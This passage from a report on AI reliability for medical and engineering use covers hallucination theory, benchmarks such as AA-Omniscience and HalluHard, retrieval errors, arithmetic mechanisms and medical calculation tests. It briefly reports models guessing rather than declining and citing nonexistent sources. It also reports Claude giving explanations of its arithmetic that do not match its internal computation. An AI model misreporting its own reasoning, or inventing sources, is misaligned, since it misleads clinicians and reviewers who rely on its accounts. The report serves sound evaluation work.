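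| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Model A is wrong on input 1, model B on input 2, model C on input 3, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. In a variation of the proof, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. It also follows that no model can eliminate all its hallucinations by checking its own output.

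The proof is sound, but it defines the truth to contradict the models. It shows that for every model there is some truth function the model gets wrong, but not whether the facts about drug doses or pressure limits form such a function. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list real problems that are too hard for models with limited computing time. One is to write out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which at n = 50 means more than a quadrillion strings. A doctor summarising a patient's notes does not need to do anything like that. The proof would also apply equally to any other program that learned only from examples and always gave an answer.

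Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they add that once it answers questions outside its training data, there will again be some truth function for which it gives false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids hallucination by answering only what it can verify. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's 2025 blog post about the paper, also says hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

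A system can also look things up. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from a database or another outside source, though they consider it an open question how well this works at scale. Even with retrieval, a model graded only on accuracy gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

The theorem also sets no error rate. A model that failed only on inputs number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would be wrong infinitely often, but on only six of the first million inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply to the theorem, accepts it but argues that it cannot explain the problems people meet in practice. For safety-critical work, this objection matters most because safety engineers need to know whether a failure rate is tolerable, and a proof that the rate is above zero does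 not establish that.

However, avoiding false statements means answering fewer questions. The database with a calculator is reliable because it refuses nearly every question a doctor might ask. Other theorists, cited by Kalai and colleagues, find that models that generalise beyond their training data must either produce some invalid text or miss part of the range of valid answers, which links hallucination to homogenisation. For a real system, it is useful to know how many questions it must decline to reach a given error rate.

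### When the model has the facts

Both theories attribute hallucinations mainly to gaps in what the model has learned or can compute. Models also give wrong answers when they have the necessary facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TrapQA to separate the two cases.

Its larger part contains 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists and one decisive fact that rules out one of them. A simplified example describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but a model may answer Einstein because his name is strongly associated with relativity, despite the "not". For each pair, the researchers also asked two separate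 questions to check whether the model gave the decisive fact correctly for each scientist.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were tested without web search, each with less and with more reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model answered both separate questions correctly. With less reasoning, for example, Claude answered both correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

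Even when Claude reasoned at length, it erred on 2.6% of the questions for which it knew both facts and on 28.9% of the rest. Longer reasoning reduced its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but it barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse with it. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt helped most. Six of the eight configurations then made no errors, and the worst erred on 3.4% of questions.

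Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are frequent in the training text and override the decisive detail. The models were not simply picking the more famous name, since every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The researchers suspect narrower associations, between a person and a particular award or institution, but could not count them without access to the training data.

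The smaller part of TrapQA covers everyday decisions instead of biography, and each prompt contains the condition that should decide the answer. One inspiration was the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on 500 questions of this kind ranged from 3.6% (Gemini) to 36.4% (DeepSeek). For example, a model advised walking, without the tractor, to a mechanic who was waiting to watch the tractor's drive belt under load.

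The questions are designed to trick models, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and Gemini helped to write the scientist questions, which may have inflated its score. A model may also answer a separate question correctly by luck. The pattern is still a warning for anyone who tests a model by quizzing it on facts. A model might correctly state that an antibiotic is a penicillin and that a patient is allergic to penicillin, yet still recommend that antibiotic when answering a long question about a chest infection for which it is the usual choice. Testing the model on whole cases could reveal this error, which a test of its medical knowledge would miss.

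### Signals of doubt

Software could hold back a model's guesses if a signal inside the model, or in the pattern of its answers, distinguished them from knowledge. There is evidence for such signals. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, help predict whether the answer is correct. GPT-6 Astra could also identify when a research question was unstudied, though it seldom made this clear in its ordinary answers.

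Disagreement between repeated answers is the easiest signal to use because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation, a form of hallucination in which a model answers without enough knowledge and gives incompatible answers when asked the same question again. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave are a clear example. Such disagreement is also why the safeguard of answering twice removed so many of Gemini 3 Pro's errors.

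The method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on the scientist questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model whose internals can be inspected. They measured how often each detector ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors based on uncertainty, including disagreement between answers, scored between 0.53 and 0.58. Those that read the model's internal activations did slightly better, at 0.57 to 0.66. The model gave many of its wrong answers confidently, with little uncertainty for a detector to pick up.

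Larger and newer models may have clearer signals, and the safeguard's success on four models from 2025 suggests that disagreement is useful for short factual questions. That success may not extend to questions where a strong association leads a model to make the same mistake on every run. A detector that could compare each answer with full profiles of both scientists scored 0.99. The other detectors lacked this evidence, and a hospital or a plant would have to supply the equivalent from its own records and manuals.

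## How often do models make things up, and does letting them search help?

Published hallucination rates for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, range from about 1% to more than 90%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) takes the low figure from OpenAI's own tests of long answers on well-documented topics. Its own test, which required the model to cite sources for its claims about medical guidelines, gave 92.8%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports 81% on short expert questions, with no access to documents. All three figures can be right because tests differ in what they count, how hard the questions are, and whether the model can search or decline to answer.

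### One set of answers, three rates

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on the AA-Omniscience questions. Out of every 100, the model got about 67 right and 24 wrong, gave partly right answers to 2 and declined 7. Those answers support three different rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
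| All questions | 24 ÷ 100 | 24% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 24 ÷ 93 | 26% |
| Questions it did not get right | 24 ÷ 33 | 73% |

Artificial Analysis publishes the last of these as its hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

It describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A nurse who asks a model about a dose needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the 26% is the better guide to that.

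News reports often confuse the two measures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that this Google model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the same figure, rounded to 4%, but as a share of the questions the model did not get right. According to Voss, Carbon got at least 45% right, which leaves at most 55 questions in 100. It therefore gave at most 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions (4.2% of 55), rather than 4.2. For Fable 5.1, the same mistake would turn 24 wrong answers per 100 questions into 73.

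A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In a ranking from before October 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. This model is very small, so it could have known only a few of the answers and must have declined nearly all the other questions.

The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. With web search, GPT-5 answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the highest possible score because about 3% of the benchmark's questions are probably faulty. Hallucination rates can vary widely even within one test. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks a model's statements against an artificial world whose contents the testers know exactly. On its 12 hardest set-ups, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average hallucination rate of 17.8%, but its rate on individual set-ups ranged from 0% to 46%. GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1%, and o3, an OpenAI model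 from 2025, did slightly better at 15.5%.

Developers' own figures need extra care. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's model leads a ranking that Google designed. However, Google kept some questions private, which makes it harder to train a model for the test.

### Answering from memory

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows when it has no documents to consult. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. A program wrote questions from authoritative publications and kept those with one short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. The grader, also a language model, marks "25" as partly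 right and "28.0" as wrong. The instructions say that the model should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer.

The main score rewards knowledge and penalises errors equally:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score for declining every question. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered more questions correctly than its rivals, but its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. By spring 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured was 57%, for GPT-5.5, and the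 lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for Grok 4.20.

In October 2026 the company replaced the questions with a harder set of 3,000, dropping those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions. But most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions do not explain the recent gains. The shares of wrong answers in the table below are calculated from the published scores.

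| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026, new version | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026, new version | at least 45% | at most 2.3% | 4.2% |

A new model can answer more questions correctly and still make more errors. Fable 5.1 got 1.8 more questions right in every 100 than its predecessor, Fable 5, but it also got about 1.8 more wrong because it declined less often, so its net score did not change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes the same tendency in another Anthropic model, whose hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

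The choice between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses k points, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12k per 100 questions, and Carbon scores 45 − 2.3k if it got exactly 45 right. The scores are equal at k = 3.5, or at a lower k if Carbon got more than 45 right. With a deduction of 9 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, Fable 5.2 scores −29 and Carbon at least 24. This comparison treats a declined question as harmless, which is true only if someone then finds the answer elsewhere, and Carbon may decline as many as half the questions.

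### Answering with citations

HalluHard is closer to the way professionals use a chatbot. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. A second model, acting as the user, generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims.

A judging program then splits the answers into single claims, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text. A claim counts as hallucinated if the program can't match the citation to a real source, or if the source does not support the claim. A true statement with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, so the rates don't measure the share of statements that are false. In programming, where citations are rare, the judging program instead checks each whole answer for invented packages, functions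 and arguments.

Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators on about 120 claims from the research questions. It agreed with them on 88% of verdicts about whether a source supported a claim, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little. The effect of search is often much larger than that:

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming | Average |
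|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most in medicine and research, where it cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by about two thirds. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 in law or to Opus 4.5 in programming, where the small rises are within the noise. In Fan and colleagues' results, newer and larger models within a family hallucinated less, from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are both about a year old, so the best models of late 2026 probably do better than the table suggests.

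Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. On the legal questions, it lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% to 28.8% at the lowest setting, 33.5% at the middle setting and 25.7% at the highest. More reasoning effort did not change Opus 4.5's rate. Models that reason for longer also tend to write longer answers with more claims and references, which creates more chances for error.

In the three fields with citations, the rate rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next. A doctor who doubts an answer may do better to start a new conversation. In programming, the rate fell with each turn, apparently because the questions became narrower.

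In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to decline questions about artworks and research papers that did not exist, and made more things up about obscure ones that did. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has a chance of being right. A test that only asks about invented drugs could therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be about a rare but real one.

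### How retrieval works

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Web search is one form of it, and a hospital can do the same with its own guidelines and records. A typical system works as follows:

1. The model, or the software around it, turns the question into a search query.
2. A search engine or a private index returns the documents most likely to be relevant. Many indexes store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query.
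3. Software extracts the text and puts the best passages into the model's input, often leaving out the rest of the document.
4. The model writes an answer and adds citations. It may also decide to search again first.

The retrieved passages make a correct answer much more likely, but nothing forces the model to keep to them when it writes its answer. It still draws on everything it learned in training, and it produces the citation the same way as the rest of the text.

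### Where errors get through

When a model searches, errors can start with the query. Jackson and colleagues note that a model needs background knowledge to search well, for example to recognise an acronym. In medical notes, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a search based on the wrong meaning returns reliable documents about the wrong subject.

Even a sensible query can return the wrong document, such as a guideline that a newer edition has replaced or an adult dosing table when the patient is a child. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues deliberately keep these retrieval errors separate from hallucinations, so a claim that accurately repeats an outdated guideline passes the test. An outdated dose can harm a patient whichever kind of error produced it, so a safety engineer would have to add retrieval errors to the published hallucination rate.

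Even when a search finds the right document, it often returns only short extracts, and the decisive figure may be in a table or footnote outside them. Fan and colleagues compared programs that judge whether sources support a model's claims. One that read only extracts agreed with human annotators on 82% of verdicts, against 88% for the one that read full texts. The tested models could not open PDF files from the links they found, which probably increased how often they made things up on research questions. Clinical guidelines and equipment manuals are often PDFs too.

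Sometimes the document is complete but does not contain the answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tests this case with 204 questions that ask for a figure missing from a long text. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing a figure in 98.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, which ran as an agent, made no errors. If the questions were independent, making no errors on 204 of them would rule out a failure rate above about 1.5%. Patient records have many such gaps, such as a potassium level that nobody has measured this week, and a plausible invented value could lead to the wrong treatment.

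The most common failure in HalluHard was citing a real source that did not support the claim. On the research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 52.6% of its claims still failed. About 46% of all its claims therefore cited a real, correctly identified source that did not support them. For Opus 4.5 with search, the figure was about 23%. One example in the paper is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference to the SimpleQA paper is correct, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

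These unsupported claims are harder to catch than invented references, which search made much less common in both models. A reader can expose an invented reference with a quick search, but has to open the source and read the relevant passage to find an unsupported claim. Checking only that each link works would have missed all of these claims.

### Tests on legal files and medical records

HalluHard's results with search come from general models that search the open web. A commercial legal or medical tool usually searches a library that its publisher maintains, which should reduce the number of outdated or unreliable documents. The model can still misread a good document, so a vendor's claim that its tool draws only on trusted sources is not evidence of a low error rate.

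Two of Artificial Analysis's tests are closer to professional work because they supply the files and grade the finished product. Its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A piece of work with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. MLCR-AA has 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records. An answer passes if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. An answer could therefore pass with an invented symptom that nothing in the record contradicts.

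Error rates are much higher when whole outputs are graded instead of individual claims, and for patient summaries the whole-output rate is more useful. Suppose a summary contains 40 statements and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99^40, or 67%, so about one summary in three contains at least one error. If the errors cluster in a few difficult records, more summaries will be free of errors, but the bad ones will contain several each.

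### From a published rate to a particular task

AA-Omniscience is the closest of these tests to asking a model for advice from memory. Gemini 4 Carbon got between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 of the questions it chose to answer wrong, depending on its exact accuracy. The relief valve on the pressure vessel is allowed to fail at most once in 150 demands, so even this cautious model would probably miss that target on questions this hard. The error rate could be far lower on routine questions, which are easier. But a doctor is more likely to consult a model about an unusual drug than a familiar one, and questions about unusual drugs resemble the benchmark's.

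A model that summarises a patient's notes is given the facts, so a test of its memory is a poor guide to how it will do. Voss quotes hallucination rates for simple summarisation from Vectara's ranking of models: 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for GPT-5.4. The older model did better, which is another reason not to choose a model for its general ability alone. A file of several hundred pages with conflicting letters is harder to summarise than a simple text, and only a test on such files would show how much harder.

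Checking a reading against a limit in a manual depends mostly on finding the right clause. An engineer can remove much of the risk of using the wrong one by giving the model the clause instead of letting it search. For a hazard list, citations can show that a hazard is real, but HalluHard's method cannot count the hazards the model omitted.

A hospital or plant that runs its own test should record right, partly right, wrong and declined answers separately, so that it can calculate whichever rate its decision requires. If the system cites sources, the testers should also record whether it found the correct, current document and whether that document supports the claim. A better index can help the system find the right document, but fixing unsupported claims requires a different model or closer checks of its output.

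## Can models be trusted with numbers?

By autumn 2026, models had proved theorems that had been open for decades. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Critics still cite weak arithmetic as a reason not to use models for drug doses or pressure limits, and some evidence supports them. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that the leading models of 2025 made more mistakes as the numbers they added grew longer, even though models were already helping mathematicians with open problems.

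Proving a theorem and getting a dose right depend on different skills. Mathematical reasoning means finding a chain of steps from assumptions to a conclusion. A model can try many chains, and a referee or a proof checker can reject the bad ones. In an exact calculation, a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Working with real figures also requires copying them unchanged from a table or a scan, keeping track of their units, and telling which of two numbers is larger.

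Models may fail even at comparing two decimals. Bie and colleagues cite a user's 2025 report that a version of GPT-5 could not solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. One plausible cause is that 5.11 comes after 5.9 in section numbers and software versions, so models are often trained on text where 5.11 is the later or larger of the two. The same confusion would lead a model to treat a reading of 2.55 bar as higher than a limit of 2.6 bar. Some older complaints no longer hold, such as failure at arithmetic in other bases, which Queen and Zou consider expired.

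### How numbers become tokens

A model receives a number as tokens, and developers split the digits in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) and Bie and colleagues describe the two most common schemes, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a third.

| How the tokeniser splits 1234567 | Models |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Qwen, Gemma 3, apparently Gemini 2.5 |
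| 123, 456, 7 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 |
| 1, 234, 567 | Trinity Large |

When a tokeniser splits numbers from the left, a token's value depends on the length of the number. In 1234567 the token "123" stands for 1.23 million, but in 12345678 it stands for 12.3 million. Splitting from the right avoids this, because the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a worse problem: 12345 may be one token while 12346 becomes "123" and "46". This happens when a tokeniser merges frequent strings of digits, whereas all the models in the table split numbers by a fixed rule.

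To measure the effect on addition, Bie and colleagues generated 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Most of its errors were misalignments, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006.

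Tokenization cannot be the whole cause, because the models that read numbers as single digits made more misalignment errors overall. But *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens improved arithmetic, so the best way to split numbers remains unsettled.

### Adding without a calculator

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two computations run in parallel. One estimates the answer at about 92, and the other finds the last digit, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

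Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. But if the right answer is 95, an estimate of 88 would lead to 85, which looks reasonable but is 10 too low.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them. In another case, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of this calculation inside the model. A reviewer should therefore not treat a model's later explanation as a record of how it reached a dose.

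Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more mathematical account, based on three models released between 2021 and 2024. They found that the models represent a number a as a position on a generalised helix, which has these coordinates:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first coordinate gives the overall size. Each cosine and sine pair works like a clock hand that returns to its starting point every T steps, so two numbers can be added by adding their angles. On the dial with T = 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of the digit 5. On the dial with T = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95.

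To test whether a model uses the helix, the researchers overwrote its internal activations for one number with the fitted helix of a second number. This pushed the output towards the new sum nearly as strongly as copying over the second number's full activations did. This way of adding is not exact. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.0% of the time and the two older models about 80%. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a rival study that attributes such addition to many separate rules of thumb. Since all this work used small or older models, the large models of 2026 may add differently.

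Adding longer numbers often involves carrying, which is a problem for a model because it writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 153, it must already have worked out that 7 + 3 makes 10, that the carried 1 raises the tens column from 9 to 10, and that this carries another 1 to the hundreds. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that Gemma and Mistral, two small models that write one digit at a time, look only one column ahead. Such a model can miss the carry from the units and start its answer with a 2 instead of a 3.

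The larger models of 2025 still made the same kind of mistake. Bie and colleagues define a close carry error as carrying from a column that adds up to 9 or failing to carry from one that adds up to 10. Close carry errors and misalignments together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The close carry errors look largely random. If p is the chance of an error on each close carry, the chance of getting all n close carries in a sum right is therefore (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for n trials without a failure.

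About a fifth of columns are close carries. If p, the chance of getting each one wrong, is 1% (an invented figure), a model gets a 75-digit sum with 15 close carries right 86% of the time. It gets a sum of three-digit numbers right 99.4% of the time, which still leaves six wrong sums in 1,000. Doses and pressures rarely have more than four digits, so tests on very long numbers make models look worse than they would be on a ward.

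### Why long multiplication is harder

Each column of an addition contains two digits and perhaps a carry. In a multiplication, the column for digit k of the answer, counting from 0 on the right, contains the products of all pairs of digits whose positions add up to k:

s_k = Σ a_i × b_j, for all i + j = k

The digit in column k is the last digit of the sum of s_k and the carry from the previous column. When both numbers have four digits, the column for k = 3 contains four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. A model that answers in one go has to combine all ten products before it writes that digit.

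In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model to multiply four-digit numbers. After standard training on questions and answers, it got less than 1% right, and a model with six times as many layers did no better. Both learned the digits at the ends of the answer but not most of those in the middle. The researchers then trained the small model on examples with written steps. For 12 × 34, such steps would be 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360 and a running total of 408. They removed the steps a few at a time until only the question and answer remained. This model got 100% right without writing any steps, because it had learned to store the products of digit pairs and retrieve them later.

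*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to how the digits are laid out. If they are in a two-dimensional grid, as in long multiplication on paper, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply them. On either account, neural networks can multiply, but ordinary training on lines of text is a poor way to teach them.

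Commercial models can get around the problem by writing out the steps before they answer. Each step is then a small product or sum, and the model can read the earlier results instead of holding them all at once. But a mistake in one step carries over into all the later ones.

### Calculators and code

A model with access to a calculator does not have to do the arithmetic itself. It writes a short program or a request, other software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model includes that result in its answer. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) observe in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that this practice has increasingly overshadowed research on how models calculate unaided.

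In the addition test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew. It still made some errors because it either did not use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer. An engineer can prevent both errors by having the software run every calculation and print the result directly. But a calculator cannot detect that it was given the wrong number, unit or formula.

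### A correct sum and the wrong dose

Suppose a six-month-old baby weighs 7 kg and needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram (an invented dose). The ward's scales show pounds, and a nurse has written "weight 15.4" in the notes. The model passes 15.4 to the calculator as kilograms:

5 mg/kg × 15.4 kg = 77 mg

The multiplication is correct, but the weight should have been 15.4 ÷ 2.205 = 7.0 kg:

5 mg/kg × 7.0 kg = 35 mg

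The baby would get 2.2 times the intended dose. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the error, because the calculator would return 77 mg every time.

The figure of 77 mg is also not obviously absurd. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability, warns that errors in weight-based doses are harder to recognise as implausible and more harmful in infants. It describes a hypothetical baby, also of 7 kg, for whom a model recommends the antibiotic gentamicin. The model reads the age and weight correctly but applies a fixed, adult-style dose that is several times too high, and cites a paediatric table that does not exist. Checking the inputs would not have caught this mistake, because the dosing rule was wrong.

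Software can reject any weight without a unit and do the conversion itself. It can also compare the weight with the patient's age, which would catch the first error, since 15.4 kg is about twice what a six-month-old usually weighs. This check is weaker for older children. It could miss a ten-year-old's weight of 70 pounds (32 kg) recorded as 70 kg, because a few ten-year-olds do weigh that much.

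### Tests on patient notes

The best-studied test of applied calculation is MedCalc-Bench (2024), which covers 55 medical calculators. Each question includes a patient's notes, and the model has to find the right values in them before applying a formula or scoring rule. Under the original scoring, a numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the right one, regardless of how the model reached it.

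Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed 108 faulty or outdated cases and graded the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. The researchers also counted the errors that Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, made on the remaining 940 cases when given code execution, a library that supplied the right formula, both, or neither.

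| Type of error | Neither | Code only | Formulas only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Wrong value extracted | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Wrong unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |

Using code removed most of the arithmetic errors but did not reduce errors in the formulas or the extracted values. Supplying the formula helped more and roughly halved the unit errors. Another model labelled the errors, and on most error types it agreed with experts only about three quarters of the time, so the small differences in the table mean little. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) also found that wrong formulas and rules caused most failures before special training.

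Newer models do much better, though they still benefit from having the formula. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) raised the accuracy of two GLM models from about 52% to between 81% and 85% by including the calculator's specification in the prompt. Using GPT-5.2-Thinking, Krohn-Grimberghe estimated the highest attainable score at 95% to 97% and attributed most of the remaining errors to wrong or ambiguous answers in the benchmark. Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. A benchmark with these flaws can rank models, but it cannot show that a model fails only once in 1,000 cases.

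Better instructions can also help with other numerical tasks. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that rewrite prompts automatically. On Formula, a test of specialised numerical reasoning, the best rewritten prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 71.1% to 85.5% without any change to the model. A hospital that tests a model with a hastily written prompt may therefore underestimate how accurate the model would be with a better one.

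### Errors that remain with tools

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, used programs to do the calculations instead of the model that reads the notes. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each of the 55 calculators, based on rules the system looked up. The researchers ran each program on eight random examples and let GPT-5.5 repair it up to four times. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then extracted the values from each patient's notes, and the program calculated the answer.

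On 1,100 cases from a corrected version of the benchmark, this system got 86.7% right. The same small model, with the same kind of special training but no programs, got 69.5%. Zhong and colleagues also quote 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote and ran its own Python code.

Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 began with a wrongly extracted value. In one case, the notes of a man with chest pain mentioned atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, but the model did not infer that he had high cholesterol, so his HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem, came out as 4 instead of 5.

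In the other 66 cases the extracted values were right but the program's answer was wrong. One program converted doses between steroids and searched for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg, a dose 19% too low. This is a systematic failure in the safety engineer's sense, because the program would repeat the mistake for every patient on hydrocortisone. Eight random examples did not expose it. Some of the 66 errors were less serious, such as an answer in the wrong format.

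Given the right values, GPT-5.5's programs produced the right answer 94.9% of the time, compared with 74.5% when the model wrote them without looking up the rules or repairing its mistakes. None of the programs crashed in either case, so a hospital using them would have received wrong answers with no error message.

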